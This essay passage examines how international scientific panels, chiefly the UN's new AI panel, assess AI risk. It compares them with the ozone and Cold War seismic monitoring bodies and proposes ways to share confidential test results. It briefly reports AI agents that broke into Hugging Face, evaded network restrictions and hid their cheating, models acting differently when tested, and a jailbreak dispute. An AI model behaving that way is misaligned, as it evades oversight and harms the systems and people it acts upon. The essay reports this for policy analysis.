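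AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report, so the team published two short updates in October and November 2025. By the February 2026 edition, several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some models had also begun to behave differently when they recognised a test. At a public session that month, Bengio named the rapid rise of AI agents as a key new risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later, and the report's account of cyber risks was soon out of date.

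The United States nominated an adviser for the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine. China supported both.

### The UN panel's mandate and members

The UN General Assembly set out the UN panel's mandate in *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a four-page resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly asked the panel to analyse "existing research" in one report a year, with shorter briefs when needed, and to inform policy without prescribing it. The 40 members serve for three years as individuals. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country.

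The Secretary-General chose 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Russia and China voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although the United States had let the resolution pass six months earlier.

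The panel nevertheless has two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, along with two from China, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, and one from Russia, Andrei Neznamov. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines. American scientists can therefore contribute, but the panel has little reason to expect help from the American agencies that test models.

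The resolution restricts the panel to non-military matters, a limit that negotiators tightened over successive drafts. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only an earlier UN agreement. In the third revision it described the resolution itself, and by the fourth, dated 17 July 2025, it applied to all of the panel's work.

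Civilian and military AI are hard to distinguish in practice, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to a hospital, a criminal and an army. A separate resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, excludes civilian AI. Neither resolution assigns anyone to assess a single model across both civilian and military uses.

### The UN panel's first report

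The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel (2026) described the report as a "broad consensus", and no member had to endorse all of it. It warned mainly that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. It found that most governments, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would obey instructions, and growing evidence that some already did not.

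The panel covered much more than the security agencies do. In one example, translation software turned a sentence in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, into "You have been given intravenous insecticides" instead of "antibiotics". A classified test of hacking skills would not reveal this danger. The panel also reported conflicting evidence on jobs. Employment of young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

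The panel's speed led to a small error. It wrote that security fixes in the Firefox browser had risen by 1,000%, from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, but those figures imply an increase of about 1,300 to 2,000%. Readers can catch the error because the panel printed the numbers and cited the source. Outside reviewers might have caught it first, but the panel mentions none in its account of its process and leaves wider consultation until after publication.

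The panel also relied heavily on the International AI Safety Report, citing it for the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams would be.

### Reactions in China and among researchers

Chinese institutions paid attention to the UN panel's report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) carried Bengio's warning that science could not rule out catastrophic harm. Within a week, a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). A state news agency's story is weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe, but it means that Chinese and American readers could read the same findings.

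Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argued that the panel had not made clear how it secured and demonstrated its independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, later alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest when nominated. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, but it does require donors' contributions to be public. The panel listed its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation.

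Others objected to how the panel described AI. Its report describes AI systems as able to "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that this definition hides the people who design and train these systems.

The panel faced the same complaint in October over its September brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) said the panel had treated careless engineering as a mystery about machines and had read human motives into text the agents produced. They wanted more emphasis on the company's legal liability. The criticism is partly unfair, because the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), gave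 neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the critics could quote the brief line by line, and anyone can now compare their reading with the panel's.

### Comparison with the ozone panels

| | Ozone panels | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol | None; governments requested it at a summit | General Assembly resolution |
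| Decision that follows | Members review the treaty's limits and can tighten them | None | None; governments discuss the report |
| Access to data | Open measurements, published research and industry experts' knowledge | Published research and company disclosures | Published research and company disclosures |
| Independence | Authors serve as individuals; no government approves the text | Writers control the text; Britain provides the secretariat | Members serve as individuals; the UN does not approve findings |
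| Rival states | Every country belongs to the treaty | China backed both editions, the United States only the first | American, Chinese and Russian members; the US government voted against the list |

Both AI groups compare fairly well with the ozone panels on independence. Participation is also less of a problem than the American vote suggests. The Soviet Union did not take part in the 1985 ozone assessment, but its scientists could still examine the published results.

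More importantly, no decision on limits depends on the report of the UN's scientific panel on AI. When the ozone panels report, governments have to consider whether the Montreal Protocol's limits are still adequate, so a government that doubts the science has a reason to object in front of the others. The UN panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days a year that cannot set limits, so a government that dislikes the report can ignore it. The resolution that created the panel schedules only one relevant decision, a review in the General Assembly's 2027–28 session that could change or end the panel's mandate.

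A weak link between scientific panels and binding rules has the advantage of giving governments less reason to interfere with the panels' reports. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy as fragile. The ozone panels have kept that balance for decades while advising on binding limits, so a stronger link does not have to compromise the science.

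### The evidence the panels cannot see

The ozone panels also rely on published research, but any country can add to it by sampling the air. The most important AI experiments need a model that only its developer has. The UN panel may consult outside experts informally, but the resolution does not oblige any company or government to answer the panel's questions. In its first report, the panel wrote that even government experts mostly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share".

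Selective publication can distort the panels' conclusions even if every published result is accurate. Suppose six companies each measure how much their model improves a novice's chance of completing a step towards a biological weapon. They find improvements of 2, 5, 8, 12, 15 and 18 percentage points, an average of 10. If only the companies with results below 10 publish them, the panel sees 2, 5 and 8, which average 5. Careful reviewers could find nothing wrong with any of the three studies. The bias could also run the other way if companies that sell security products prefer to publish alarming results.

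Some experts on the panels may know more than they can publish. A researcher who has tested a model under a confidentiality agreement cannot cite the result, and her colleagues cannot evaluate it.

The US order against Anthropic raised a question that the panels could not answer: did the Fable 5 jailbreak really give attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere? An expert would have needed this evidence:

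| Evidence | Who had it | What the panel could use |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's report on the jailbreak | Amazon, Anthropic, US officials and a few outsiders | Public comments by people who had read it |
| Tests of the same tasks on other models | Anthropic | Anthropic's summary, without the prompts |
| CAISI's tests of the safeguards | CAISI and Anthropic | Anthropic's description |
| AISI's tests before release | AISI and Anthropic | Remarks in the House of Lords |
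| The NSA's view and intelligence about a Chinese group | US officials | Anonymous claims in the press |

The panel could have explained what a jailbreak is and which tests would settle the dispute, but it could not have said who was right.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had more information about the Hugging Face case. For its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, it drew on disclosures by both companies and on METR's investigation, which let it describe in detail how the agents got around network restrictions and tried to hide their cheating. The panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control, and it pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. If another developer had a similar incident and did not disclose it, the panel would have no way to know.

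Biological weapons are even harder for the panel to assess. It listed their malicious use by non-state groups among the subjects it could not draw confident conclusions about. Relevant results exist, including those from AISI's private questions, but the panel can see only the averages. A state's own weapons programme would normally fall outside the panel's mandate.

### Governments that test models together

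Some governments already share their methods. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates.

The members run the same tests and compare their results. In a first trial, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the score. Two governments that disagree about a model may therefore simply have tested it differently. A later exercise covered ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English.

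Both exercises used open-weight models, so no developer had to disclose secrets. The network does not give its members a right to one another's classified results. The UN panel counted the network among several forums that were helpful but "thematic, partial and ad hoc". China does not belong to the network, but it could still use the published methods on the same models and report any differences.

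### How Cold War rivals pooled seismic data

Military rivals have shared sensitive technical work before. By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but continued underground. A complete ban would be hard to enforce unless other countries could tell a distant explosion from an earthquake. In July 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Over the next 20 years, the group designed a worldwide exchange of seismic data.

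The Group of Scientific Experts, which the Geneva disarmament conference set up to design a seismic network for monitoring a nuclear test ban, had members from both Cold War alliances and from neutral countries. Governments appointed them, which made them less independent than the scientists who wrote the ozone assessments. The conference told them not to judge whether their network would be good enough to verify a ban, so they could keep working in the early 1980s, when negotiations on a ban had stopped.

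The experts divided the data into two levels. At Level I, stations routinely reported a few measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. At Level II, they supplied full recordings on request. Locating an event means finding four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time), which takes arrival times from at least four stations, preferably on different sides of the event. Sharing helped because few countries had stations all around a rival's test site.

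In a 1984 trial, 37 countries sent Level I data from about 75 stations over the network that WMO uses for weather reports. The Soviet Union had resisted a wider exchange of full recordings but accepted it in 1986. A second trial in 1991 used full recordings, with data centres in Washington, Moscow, Stockholm and Canberra.

Governments still chose which stations to contribute. The United States kept much of its military detection network secret, and neither superpower routinely disclosed the size of its explosions or the geology of its test sites. These gaps mattered. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size Y, in kilotons, from its seismic magnitude m. The formula depends on the rock:

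Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A Soviet explosion of 150 kilotons, the limit under a 1974 treaty, would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An American analyst who used the formula for Nevada tests would calculate roughly 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. US agencies corrected for the difference in rock but argued for years about the size of the correction, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The dispute eased after 1988, when each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site.

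The group's work became the basis for the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The system is designed to have 321 stations, 170 of them seismic, and the treaty organisation sends the data to its member states, which draw their own conclusions. The system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The treaty has never entered into force. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

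AI would be harder to monitor this way because a private test of a model produces nothing like seismic waves, which cross borders. But governments could copy the two levels of data exchange by routinely sharing each test's score, cost, number of attempts and conditions in a common format, and considering requests for full transcripts case by case.

### Proposals for sharing part of the evidence

In its September press release, the UN panel pointed to incident reporting in aviation as one model. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before publishing them. AI companies could report to a similar body, and the UN panel could look for patterns across companies. However, because there are only a few leading AI developers, compared with thousands of pilots, readers could often guess which company was involved, much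 as chemical companies could work out a competitor's production from a national total.

Another option is a public summary with a classified annex. A few panel members with security clearances would read the secret tests and report whether the results supported the published evidence. They might write that three classified tests agreed with it and a fourth did not. The main objection is that governments grant clearances mostly to their own citizens and to allies. The United States would not show an NSA test to the panel's Chinese or Russian members, who would have to accept their colleagues' word. Officials could also weaken the summary, as they did with the public paper on Iraq in 2002. To prevent this, the scientists who read the annex would need the final say over the summary's conclusions, with officials able to remove only specific secrets.

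Engineers have proposed a way for testers to evaluate a company's AI model without either side revealing its secrets. The company loads an encrypted copy of the model into a sealed part of a computer chip, and the testers load their encrypted questions. The chip runs the test and releases only the results both sides agreed to share, with a signed record of the software it used. OpenMined, a nonprofit, tried this with AISI and Anthropic, using a public model and public data in place of secret ones.

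This would protect both the model and the questions, but testers often find problems by exploring, which a fixed test does not allow. Testers would also need proof that the company had loaded the same model it sells. A Chinese expert might also distrust the chip, since American companies design most advanced chips.

A government that cannot yet publish a result could still prove later that it had not changed it. In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a method for nuclear weapons declarations that would also work here. For example, AISI could have put its full results for Fable 5 through a standard formula in June 2026 and published the resulting 64-character code. If it released the results a year later, anyone could put them through the same formula and compare the codes. Changing a single score would produce a different code.

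AISI would first have to add a long random number to the file. Otherwise, if the file contained only a score from 0 to 100, an outsider could calculate all 101 possible codes and find the match. The method would not show whether the test was sound or whether AISI had left out other tests.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could, without any new powers, send every leading developer and testing agency the same short list of questions before its next annual report, then print the answers and name those who refused. The panel will present that report in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Companies might reply with little more than publicity, and the US government might not reply at all, but other governments would know which results exist and who is withholding them.
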